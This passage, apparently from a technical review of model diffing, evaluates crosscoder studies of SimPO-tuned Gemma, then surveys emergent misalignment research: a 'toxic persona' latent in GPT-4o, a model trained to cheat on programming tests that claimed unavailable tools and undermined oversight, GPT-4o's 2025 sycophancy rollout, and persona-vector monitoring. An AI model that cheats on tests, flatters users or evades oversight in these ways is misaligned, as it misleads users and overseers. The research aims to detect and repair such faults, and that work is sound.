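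| Linguistic skills (whole class) | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Information processing (whole class) | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Error handling (whole class) | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

The paper's fine-grained appendix is consistent with these counts. For example, hallucination detection lost three latents, which accounts for the whole decline in its class, error handling.

The safety class gained one latent. Most of the reported 32.8% increase comes from the total falling from 112 latents to 89, which makes a class with the same number of latents in both models appear to grow by 26% (112 / 89 = 1.26). Information processing lost three latents, but the paper reports a 6% gain.

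Differences this small could easily be due to chance. If the two models' five hallucination-detection latents were scattered at random among all 201 latents, a split at least as unlikely as four to one would occur about 39% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small counts. For instruction following, with two latents in one model and four in the other, the figure is 41%. A chi-squared test on all seven classes together gives 2.2 with six degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.90), so there is no statistical evidence that the two models' latents are distributed differently across the classes.

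These tests can't show that nothing changed. If the true shares were 3.57% and 1.12%, the researchers would have needed about 600 latents from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. But the tests also favor the paper's claims in two ways. They don't account for the fact that hallucination detection and instruction following stood out from 30 categories because their changes were large, or for variation between crosscoders. The two sets of latents come from separate training runs, and Paulo and Belrose found that a different random seed alone can change most of an SAE's latents. Boughorbel and colleagues report no repeat runs.

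They also analysed a version of Gemma trained with DPO. They report that error handling rose by 32% and safety fell by 9%, the opposite of SimPO's effects, and take this as a sign that the two methods change a model differently. The number of error-handling latents went from seven to nine, and the number of safety latents from 18 to 16. The chi-squared test on all seven classes gives a p-value of about 0.96.

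### Why a share of latents is not a measure of skill

The main problem, which better statistics would not solve, is that the number of latents in a category is weak evidence of how well a model performs the corresponding skill. A crosscoder might represent hallucination detection with one broad latent or with four narrow ones. If SimPO had merged four weak features into one strong feature, the count would fall even though the skill had improved.

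The study also counts only latents that the base model lacks. A model probably learns most of its arithmetic in pretraining, so its arithmetic features would be shared with the base model and missing from the counts. SimPO could damage all of them without changing the reported shares.

The design also doesn't show that any particular latent disappeared, because the researchers didn't match the latents of the instruction-tuned model with those of the SimPO model. The three "missing" hallucination latents might have close counterparts in the other crosscoder, but these might have narrowly failed the latent scaling test, or Claude might have put them in a different category.

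The evidence does not fully support the labels. The paper defines a hallucination-detection latent as one that identifies when the model is making something up, but Claude saw only texts from the crosscoder's training data. A latent that is active when a user complains about a false answer could easily get this label even if it plays no part in checking the model's own answers. The researchers also did not test whether the labels predicted activity on new text, a test that Minder and colleagues had run on theirs.

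The claim about mathematics is the weakest. Boughorbel and colleagues write that technical capabilities such as code and mathematics fell by 17.4%, but none of their 30 categories is for mathematics. The figure is for a class called "specialized capabilities", which includes business emails, creative writing and role-play as well as code. The class went from 32 latents to 21. Of the 11 lost latents, five concerned the model's descriptions of itself and three concerned code.

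### Comparison with the models' behaviour

Boughorbel and colleagues compare their findings with scores from LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Its "style control" option estimates how much of a model's rating comes from the look of its answers. It does this by adding terms for style to the regression behind the ratings, according to LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site. The term for length uses the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A 20-token difference therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

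The SimPO model's lead over the instruction-tuned model was as follows:

| Category | Lead in points | Lead with style control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | +20 | +15 |
| Instruction following | +12 | +8 |
| Coding | +19 | +6 |
| Mathematics | +10 | −12 |
| Chinese | +40 | +27 |

These ratings don't match the latents very well. The share of instruction-following latents more than doubled, but the model gained less on instruction following than overall. Coding improved slightly, although the share of code latents fell. Of these categories, the model did worse only in mathematics, which had no latent category. Boughorbel and colleagues also mention declines in Japanese and Korean on LMArena that their latents did not capture. They suggest that the crosscoder's training text may have contained too little of these languages. For a developer, this is an important failure, because the diff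 missed a possible regression that appeared in users' votes.

The ratings are imprecise. On hard prompts, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) rates the SimPO model at 1,267 points, plus or minus 11, based on 2,564 votes, and the instruction-tuned model at 1,251, plus or minus 6, based on 14,813 votes. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 12.5 points. The margins for mathematics and coding are probably no smaller, so a drop of 12 and a gain of 6 could both be noise. Even a true drop of 12 points would mean that the SimPO model wins about 48% of the comparisons instead of 50%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes other problems, such as companies privately testing models and publishing selected scores, but these matter more for ranking competing companies than for comparing two versions of an open model.

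Gemma's scores on benchmarks with fixed answers barely changed after SimPO. Meng and colleagues report that its GSM8K score went from 87.4% to 88.0% and its MMLU score from 72.7% to 72.2%, while its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. The crosscoder therefore has no clear mathematical regression to explain. GSM8K answers did become shorter on average, from 395 to 341 on the length measure in Princeton NLP's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, but they were no less accurate.

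None of these tests measures hallucination, the most worrying of the reported losses. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO raised TruthfulQA scores in all four of their Llama and Mistral set-ups, but they give no figure for Gemma. A Gemma score would not settle the question anyway, since *HalluLens* (2025) argues that TruthfulQA measures factual accuracy rather than hallucination and that some of its reference answers are wrong. A more direct test would be to ask both models about invented people, books and drugs, and count how often each makes up an answer.

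### The case for looking beyond benchmarks

Boughorbel and colleagues give good reasons not to rely on benchmarks alone. The questions may have been in a model's training data, developers can tune models to a popular test, and each test covers only a few skills. Human votes cover more, but a response's style can sway voters.

But Boughorbel and colleagues go further, writing that these shifts are "only visible through model diffing". Their study can't support this, because they did not test either model for hallucinations or compare the two models' answers to ordinary prompts. As an alternative to model diffing, they tried probing small models on about 100 datasets, but the probes did too well on many of them to reveal differences. Output diffing would have been a better comparison because, like model diffing, it needs no prior idea of what has changed.

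Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "cannot definitively establish causal relationships" between the latents and performance. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which describes the method as attributing performance gaps to specific capabilities. On a poster about the study, they more fairly present the results as preliminary findings.

### Tests that could make it a diagnosis

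No one seems to have published an independent replication. But Boughorbel and colleagues released their crosscoders and data, so other researchers could check much of the work without training anything new. They could first test whether the latents that are much weaker in the SimPO model are active on questions where its answers are worse. They could also mix the 113 and 92 latents and relabel them without giving the labelling model each latent's group.

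For hallucinations, the first step is to test whether the SimPO model makes up more answers than the instruction-tuned model. If it does, the researchers could add the four hallucination-detection directions to its activations and check whether it makes up fewer, using random latents as a control. Removing the same four latents from the instruction-tuned model should make it make up more. Training several crosscoders with different seeds would show whether a drop from four latents to one is larger than the usual variation between runs.

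In this case, a data ablation would also be a practical way to look for the cause. According to Princeton NLP, the preference tuning took about 100 minutes on eight H100s, so a developer with the same hardware could retrain the model on more than a dozen subsets of the data in a day.

A better subject for this kind of study would be a model that has clearly lost a skill, and Meng and colleagues describe one in a later appendix. After users complained about the Llama 3 8B models trained with SimPO, the team repeated the training at several learning rates:

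| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The GSM8K scores come from a different test set-up than the team's earlier ones, so only the differences within the table are comparable. Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ lowered the model's mathematics score by almost 20 points. Retraining therefore identified a cause without examining the model's internals. It didn't show what the higher rate had damaged, or why Gemma's GSM8K score stayed at 87.4% after training at the same rate. Meng and colleagues suggest that the two models differ in some underlying way that deserves investigation.

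The Llama models trained at the two higher rates would make a good test for model diffing. Both had the same kind of preference tuning, but one lost much of its mathematical ability and the other kept it. The model that kept it would serve as a control, which the Gemma study lacked, because any latent that weakened equally in both is unlikely to explain the loss.

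## Diagnosing unintended behaviour shifts

Model diffing has had better results with changes in a model's behaviour than with lost skills. Most of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on coding tasks answered with insecure code. The models then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational, so the security flaws alone were not enough to cause it.

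### Tracing the shift to a persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. They scored each copy by the percentage of its replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

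They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining text.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and measured how much each latent's average activation changed.
3. They ranked the latents by their average increase over nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.
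4. They steered the original model with each of these, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of replies became incoherent. They kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment, and steered the misaligned models away from them.
5. They read the texts on which these ten latents were most active.

The strongest was latent #10, named for its tenth-largest increase. It is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm.

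Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including some who would give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens such a character because this makes those answers more likely, and the character's other behaviour becomes more likely too. Some evidence for this can be found without access to activations. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, it sometimes wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona" while working out its reply.

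The steering result shows that the toxic persona direction already had this effect in GPT-4o before the fine-tuning. The SAE can't show whether fine-tuning also created new features, because its latents come from the base model.

Wang and colleagues also tested a wider range of behaviours. The last column but one gives the range over eight models trained on wrong answers about mathematics, science, health or cars:

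| Behaviour | GPT-4o steered with toxic persona | GPT-4o steered with sarcasm and satire | Trained on wrong answers | Original GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall misalignment | 57% | 38% | 56–71% | 0% |
| Illegal recommendations | 54% | 43% | 83–96% | 0% |
| Made-up facts | 16% | 81% | 98–100% | 0% |
| Factually incorrect answers | 0% | 22% | 61–92% | 0% |

A single latent can therefore reproduce most of the overall misalignment, but none of the ten latents raised factual incorrectness above 22%. Fine-tuning trained the models to give wrong answers, and no single direction accounts for what they learned.

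### An early sign, and a repair that didn't need one

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by reading models' replies, not by diffing. Output diffing can also detect it. Kempf and colleagues used it to find a misaligned Qwen model's harmful advice in replies to ordinary prompts. Access to a model's internals would be more valuable if it revealed a shift before it appeared in the replies.

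Wang and colleagues found some evidence that a latent's activity can signal misalignment before it shows in a model's answers. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment became noticeable when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona latent was already substantially more active when 5% of the answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still at or near zero.

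The latent also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts. In other tests, this model claimed to have used tools it didn't have in 17.8% of cases, compared with 6.6% for a model trained on honest solutions, and it undermined human oversight in 45.7% of cases, compared with 22.9%. A developer who looked only at the misalignment score would have missed these problems, but the change in the latent would have given them a reason to investigate.

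In both experiments, the researchers already knew which latent to watch because they had found it in models that were openly misaligned. They also ranked latents by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, but a developer would have had to pick them out by reading the labels. Wang and colleagues did not test whether steering could identify the important latents without a known behaviour to measure. They acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, with brief, narrow training and a prominent fault that a grader could recognise.

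Reversing the shift took very little good data. Wang and colleagues started with the model trained on insecure code, which had a misalignment score of 17.7%, and trained it further on secure code, four examples per step. The score fell to 4.1% after 10 steps and to 0.1% after 30 steps, or 120 examples, although a summary table in the paper lists 200 examples. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5% after 35 steps. On the wider set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

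This repair doesn't depend on the diff, since a developer who knew only that the model had become malicious after training on bad code could have tried training it on good code next. The diff offers an explanation of why correct health advice should help a model damaged by bad code, which would otherwise be puzzling.

### Why the largest change may not be the cause

Wang and colleagues' results show that ranking latents by change is a poor way to find the cause of a behaviour shift. Nine latents increased more than the toxic persona latent, but none of them was among the ten that controlled misalignment best. One of those ten ranked only 573rd by increase. The researchers found it only because they tested 1,000 latents by steering, which takes a lot of compute.

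Open models show the same problem. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on harmful medical, legal or security advice. For each, they trained a second copy on good advice about the same subject and ranked latents by the difference between the two copies, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. But most of the 200 latents that had risen most had no obvious connection with misalignment, and a latent's rank did not correlate with its effect when used for steering.

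The researchers therefore read the labels and picked about 30 candidates per model that matched themes earlier studies had linked to misalignment, such as jailbreaks, deception and sarcasm. About a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of the aligned model's replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after the harmful fine-tuning.

As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with random latents from the same lists of 200. These caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of replies on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen candidates. The labels were useful, but only because the researchers knew what kind of fault to look for.

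Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, offer a way to rank latents by their likely effect. The method uses only the faulty model. They take prompts to which it sometimes replies well and sometimes badly, and estimate how much each latent contributed to the bad reply. For a latent with direction d, the estimate at each token of the prompt is

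δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the reply. The gradient measures how a small change in the activation would affect the probability of that reply. The formula approximates how much the loss would increase if the activation's component along d returned to its average value. Calculating that exactly would take a separate run for each of about two million latents, while the approximation needs only one gradient.

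Suppose a latent is 2 units above its average, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad reply by 0.2 and raises the loss on the good reply by 0.1. Then δ is 0.4 for the bad reply and −0.2 for the good one, a difference of 0.6. Another latent might be 10 units above its average but have no effect on the loss of either reply. Ranking by activation change would put the second latent first, even though its attribution is zero.

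Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared ranking latents by attribution with ranking them by activation change on two models. One gave broadly malicious replies after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of good and bad replies from the first model and 148 from the second. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the model towards or away from the fault than the top 100 by activation change did. Their average effect was also larger.

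The same latent topped both attribution rankings. It activates on emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme language. It raised misalignment by 53% in one case and undesirable validation by 40% in the other, the largest effect of any latent tested. So one feature can contribute to two seemingly unrelated faults, and its label may not describe either well.

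The approximation is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the latent's actual and average values, so the steering tests are still needed. Attribution also requires a behaviour that someone has already noticed and can grade. The ranking doesn't use the earlier model, so the method isn't really model diffing. Once a developer has examples of a fault, comparing the new model's good and bad replies may be a better way to find the cause than comparing the new model with the old one.

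### What fine-tuning suppressed

These studies mainly look for what fine-tuning strengthened, but a developer may also want to know what it weakened. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 latents in GPT-4o whose activation fell the most after training on bad advice. Many of the important ones are active on explanations, advice and answers to questions.

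Ranking latents by how much they changed sometimes identifies important ones. The latent that fell the most is also the most effective at repairing the model, and steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. It is especially active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which suggests that it represents the model's usual role as an assistant.

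But steering the original model away from these weakened latents often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that these latents protect against misalignment, whereas the toxic persona latent drives it. Restoring a weakened latent can therefore repair a fault that its loss didn't cause, so developers can't establish the cause from successful steering alone.

### Whether one persona explains the shift

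In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation, arguing that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts, as ordinary learning does. For several open models, they averaged the original model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from this average. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful replies to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Instructing a model to be evil produced no such pattern.

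The correlation may look stronger than it is, because Li and colleagues grouped up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model. It is still useful for choosing which prompts to test before training.

The researchers also found that different datasets don't always move a model in the same direction. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of about −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

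This is hard to reconcile with a single evil persona that all bad training activates. It conflicts less with Wang and colleagues' results than it seems to, because they found several relevant latents, and different datasets activated different combinations of them. The model trained on insecure code had the most unusual combination. A developer shouldn't assume that a direction found after one training run will explain the behaviour shift after the next.

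### Monitoring a known trait

A developer who is worried about a particular trait can measure it without training SAE. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that starts from the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy. The program generates prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, runs the model on both, and compares its activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the persona vector as the difference between the two averages:

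v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To monitor training, the developer runs each checkpoint on the same prompts and measures how far the average activation has moved along v:

shift = (average for the new checkpoint − average for the old model) · v / ‖v‖

If the vector has length 4 and the shift is 1, the model has moved a quarter of the way from replies without the trait to replies with it.

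Anthropic tested the method on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly with three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. When system prompts encouraged a trait to varying degrees, the model's activity along the vector before it replied indicated how strongly the reply would show that trait. The researchers also built datasets that changed the models' behaviour. Training on one of them, a set of wrong answers to mathematics questions, made the models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up. A developer who notices only the drop in mathematical ability might therefore miss that the same data also changed the model's disposition.

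According to Anthropic, movement along a vector can reveal a behaviour shift during training, and the vectors predicted well which datasets would cause which traits. The announcement gives no correlation for either claim, so a developer can't tell from it how large a shift should stop a training run. Anthropic also uses the vectors to screen training data and steer models during training.

A vector is useful for monitoring only if it keeps its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it does, since vectors extracted early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B could still steer the finished chat model. Extraction can also fail, because some models don't display a trait even when told to. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector from a related fine-tuned model can work in these cases. It leaves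 open whether its wider findings about which traits are easy to steer hold after fine-tuning.

The main limitation is that the vector can only reveal changes in a trait that someone has already named. A developer who has thought of sycophancy can also write an evaluation for it, though the vector may still take less compute to check at every checkpoint and may show a shift before the replies change.

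### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o's shift towards sycophancy passed OpenAI's evaluations. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the changes the company suspects of causing it, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial individually. In its first statement, OpenAI had said that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

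OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems, but none of the evaluations used to decide whether to release a model measured it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable trial with users and released the update.

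The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy to its release evaluations and said that behaviour problems could block future launches.

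OpenAI's account doesn't mention any comparison of the two versions' internals, so nobody outside the company knows whether one would have revealed the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI lacked an evaluation that it already had reason to run. A sycophancy vector might have detected the shift, but the company would have needed to think of measuring sycophancy, and Anthropic did not publish its method for finding such vectors until August. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a similar fault, undesirable validation, but they began with replies that already showed it.

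A search for any change at all would have been harder. The update combined several kinds of training, so many latents would probably have changed for harmless reasons, and someone would have had to identify the important ones. Anthropic's interpretability team reports in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which concern only syntax or word choice. When the team studied Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, it used contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant groups of features, and it reports varying success with such workarounds.

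### Why dispositions may be easier to diagnose than skills

These tools may work well for dispositions because a single direction can represent one. A sarcastic or malicious character affects every sentence in roughly the same way, so pushing every activation in the same direction can produce it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that if fine-tuning adds the same multiple of a persona vector to every activation, it is mathematically equivalent to steering with that vector.

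A skill such as arithmetic needs different information at each step. To add 347 and 586, a model has to represent those particular digits and carry a one at the right moments. Adding the same vector at every token can't supply the information needed to reach 933. Recalling a detail from a long document similarly requires the model to find the right passage and copy the right words.

Only the first half of this explanation has direct experimental support. Steering experiments on GPT-4o and several open models show that one direction can produce or suppress much of a behaviour shift. The claim about skills is mostly conjecture, because none of these studies applied the same diffing method to both a changed disposition and a lost skill. Some indirect evidence supports it. Prakash and colleagues needed 72 attention heads to reproduce a simple object-tracking skill, and Ma and colleagues found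 no single latent that qualified as a reasoning feature. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one latent was enough to make GPT-4o malicious, but none came close to making it as inaccurate as the models trained on wrong answers.

The difference may also come partly from the choice of cases. Researchers produced emergent misalignment on purpose by training on narrow data, which makes the change easier to find. Accidental faults may be harder to trace to particular features, although some have an obvious candidate. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses language-specific latents to train multilingual models out of occasionally switching to the wrong language.

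The division between dispositions and skills isn't strict either. A model that can still do arithmetic but has stopped writing out its working has changed in disposition, and steering with one direction might be enough to reverse the change. The Llama model that lost almost 20 points on GSM8K would be a good test. If steering with a single direction restores most of those points and random directions do not, the model probably kept the skill but stopped using it. If no single direction helps, the developer has reason to look for damage spread over several layers or steps, though the search may have missed the right direction.

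## From a diagnosis to the training data and a repair

Finding a damaged layer or a suspicious latent doesn't identify the training data or setting that caused the damage. Developers need to find that cause to prevent the regression in the next training run, but they can sometimes repair the current model without it.

### What data ablation costs

The training settings are worth testing before the data, because a single run may be enough. When Meng and colleagues halved the learning rate for the Llama model that had lost arithmetic ability, they recovered 93% of the loss on GSM8K and kept 67% of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. Both figures matter for any repair, because undoing the new skill is an easy way to restore the old one.

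If the settings are not to blame, the developer can turn to data ablation. Suppose the fine-tuning data come from 12 sources. Leaving out one source at a time takes 12 training runs. If a single source is to blame, repeated halving is quicker:

1. Remove six sources and retrain. If the skill survives, the harmful source is among those six. Otherwise, it is among the other six.
2. Put everything back except three of the six suspects, and retrain.
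3. Keep dividing the suspects until only one is left, which takes three or four runs in total.

The 12 runs would take 20 hours on the hardware that tuned Gemma 2 9B in 100 minutes, and the four halving runs would take less than seven. But a developer with enough hardware can do the 12 runs at the same time, while each halving run has to wait for the previous one to finish.

Halving can fail when sources interact. If two sources each contain enough harmful data to cause the whole loss, removing only one of them changes nothing. Unless a run happens to remove both, the developer will blame a harmless source by elimination. A further run that removes only that source would expose the mistake. Testing every pair of the 12 sources would take 66 runs, whereas fine-tuning on each source alone takes 12 short runs and shows which sources can cause the loss by themselves. If the loss occurs only when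 two sources are combined, halving finds one of them. Removing that one is enough for a repair, although the developer might have preferred to drop the other.

Removing data also shortens the training, and less training may itself cause less damage. The developer should therefore replace the removed examples with harmless ones or repeat some of the remaining ones, so that every run has the same number of steps. If the drop is only a few points, the developer also needs to repeat each run with a second random seed, which doubles the compute.

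Even if a diff pointed straight to the right source, the developer would still need one run to confirm it, so model diffing would save at most three of the four runs. It could save much more when several sources interact, or when the harmful examples are scattered through all 12 sources. In the second case, the developer can't find them by retraining once for each of a million examples.

### Scoring examples by their gradients

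Data attribution estimates the effect of each training example without retraining. The simplest form uses gradients. The gradient g(z) is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss on example z fastest. A training step on z moves the weights the opposite way, by −η × g(z), where η is the learning rate. The loss on a failing test question q therefore changes by about

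change in loss on q ≈ −η × g(q) · g(z)

If the learning rate is 0.01 and the product of the two gradients is −3, training on z raises the loss on q by 0.03. The developer can add up these changes over all the examples in a source and over several checkpoints to estimate how much harm the source did.

Influence functions estimate how the finished model would differ if one example had been missing from the start. Removing example z from a training set of n examples changes the loss on q by about

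(1 / n) × g(q) · H⁻¹ g(z)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The matrix accounts for how the other examples would pull the weights back. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so in practice researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ran until the loss stopped falling, but most fine-tuning stops well before that.

Both methods are local, meaning they rely on measurements near particular values of the weights. Su and Zhang's local model predicted small changes well but actual forgetting badly. On the facts where their simplified bound failed, the results varied between training runs by a median of 14.6 times as much as the model predicted. They also prove that two systems can match exactly in a region, including any number of derivatives, and still differ by any amount in the probability of a later event outside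 it, so more precise measurements at the old weights can't solve this problem. Measuring at several checkpoints should help, because it follows the model through the region where the damage happens.

Su and Zhang did not test whether gradients can rank training data, which is easier than predicting whether a particular fact will survive. A ranking can be useful even if the predicted effect sizes are wrong, as long as the developer confirms it by removing the top-ranked data and retraining.

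Jin and Ren (2025), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, predict which old examples a new task will damage. They fine-tuned models on many tasks and recorded the forgetting in a grid, with one row per task and one column per old example. A few simple patterns accounted for much of each grid. In the simplest case, the damage to example j from task i is

damage(i, j) ≈ aᵢ × bⱼ

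where aᵢ is how harmful the task is and bⱼ is how fragile the example is. Suppose one task raises the loss on two old examples by 0.2 and 0.1, and a new task raises the loss on the first by 0.4. The formula predicts a rise of 0.2 on the second. The developer can therefore measure a small sample of old examples after the new training and fill in the rest.

This approach did better than earlier methods that used a language model to learn how tasks and examples relate, and it needs no access to activations. However, it identifies what a developer should protect, but not which new data cause the harm. Su and Zhang also point out that such forecasts only rank examples by risk, without estimating how likely each one is to survive fine-tuning.

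### Scoring examples by a latent or a direction

If a diff has produced a suspect direction v, the developer can look for training examples that activate it. A simple score is the average activation over the tokens of the reply, measured along v:

score(x) = average of h · v / ‖v‖

Some prompts activate the direction regardless of the reply, so it helps to subtract the score of the old model's reply to the same prompt. Suppose a training reply scores 3.0 and the old model's reply scores 2.5, while for another prompt the two scores are 1.0 and −1.0. The first training reply has the higher score, but the model would have to move four times as far along the direction to match the second (2.0 versus 0.5).

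Anthropic's researchers used this difference to screen data with persona vectors, which they had extracted by contrasting replies with and without a trait. They scored real chat data, then fine-tuned models on high-scoring samples, low-scoring samples or samples chosen without regard to score. Models trained on the high-scoring samples showed more of the trait. A language model used as a filter had not flagged some of these samples, such as romantic role-play, which increased sycophancy.

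This is good evidence that the scores can identify data that cause a shift, but weaker evidence that removing those data would prevent one. The remaining examples might each contribute a little and together still cause the shift. The direct test is to remove the highest-scoring 5% of the data and retrain, then do the same with a random 5% from the same sources.

A screen may not need to remove every bad example. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4o, misalignment became noticeable when about 25% of the health advice was bad. If half of 1,000 examples are bad and a screen removes 80% of those, 100 bad examples remain among 600, or 17%. A model trained on the remaining data would probably pass the misalignment test. But the toxic persona latent responded to much smaller shares of bad advice, so the screened data might still cause a smaller shift that the test doesn't detect.

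Scoring data for a lost skill is harder, because the examples that activate an arithmetic feature most strongly may teach arithmetic well. Masip and colleagues' toy model suggests that harmful examples activate the feature but give it a different role or none. A more suitable score would be −g · d, where d is the direction of the weakened feature and g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Training tends to push the activation along −g, so a negative score means the example would weaken the feature. This score extends the methods above, and a developer would have to check it by ablation before trusting it.

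### Repairs that work without a diff

In replay, the developer mixes some of the old training data into the new. The amount can be small, since a few good examples were enough to restore Llama 2's refusals and reverse GPT-4o's misalignment. When choosing what to replay, Jin and Ren gave more weight to the examples they expected the model to forget, and this reduced forgetting by a statistically significant amount.

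A developer who starts from an open model may not have its original training data. They can instead have the old model answer a range of prompts and train the new model on those answers. Replay makes training longer, and it can also slow down learning the new skill if the old and new data call for different behaviour. Replay doesn't require a diff, but a diff might indicate how much replay to use. If later layers are only using an intact feature incorrectly, a little should be enough, but lost capacity has to be rebuilt, which probably takes more.

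Merging needs even less, since it uses only saved checkpoints and a test. Hugging Face repaired SmolLM3's handling of long texts by merging the later model with an earlier checkpoint in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1. The developer can try several proportions without any training and plot the old skill against the new one. But a merge moves every weight back towards the old model, so it may also undo some of what the fine-tuning was meant to achieve.

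A developer can also change how the model learns the new skill. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own attempts. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old skills significantly better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's predictions on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence.

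Suppose a model can answer a question correctly in two ways, and it uses the first 60% of the time and the second 1% of the time. If the training examples all use the second way, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to switch. Reinforcement learning rewards both, but the model mostly tries the first, so it gets better at what it already does. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts therefore produces a model closer to the old one than supervised fine-tuning does.

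The benefit may depend on the training recipe. Harmon and colleagues saw little difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and supervised training on reasoning examples. Reinforcement learning also uses more compute, because the model generates its answers during training, and it requires a way to score those answers. Tracking the KL divergence takes little compute and requires only the models' output probabilities, but it can't replace a test of each skill, as Llama's loss of arithmetic under SimPO showed.

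### Repairs that use a direction

Two methods act on the model's activations during fine-tuning. Both need a direction for the unwanted behaviour, which a diff can supply.

The first is steering during training. In Anthropic's work on persona vectors, researchers added the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations while the model trained on data that would otherwise have taught it that trait. If fitting the data requires a shift of 1 along the vector and the developer adds 1, the weights don't need to change to produce that shift. After training, the developer stops adding the vector, and the model returns to its usual behaviour. The researchers reported that this limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU, whereas steering against a trait after training made the model less capable. This method doesn't require a diff, because the vector comes from one model's replies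 to contrasting prompts.

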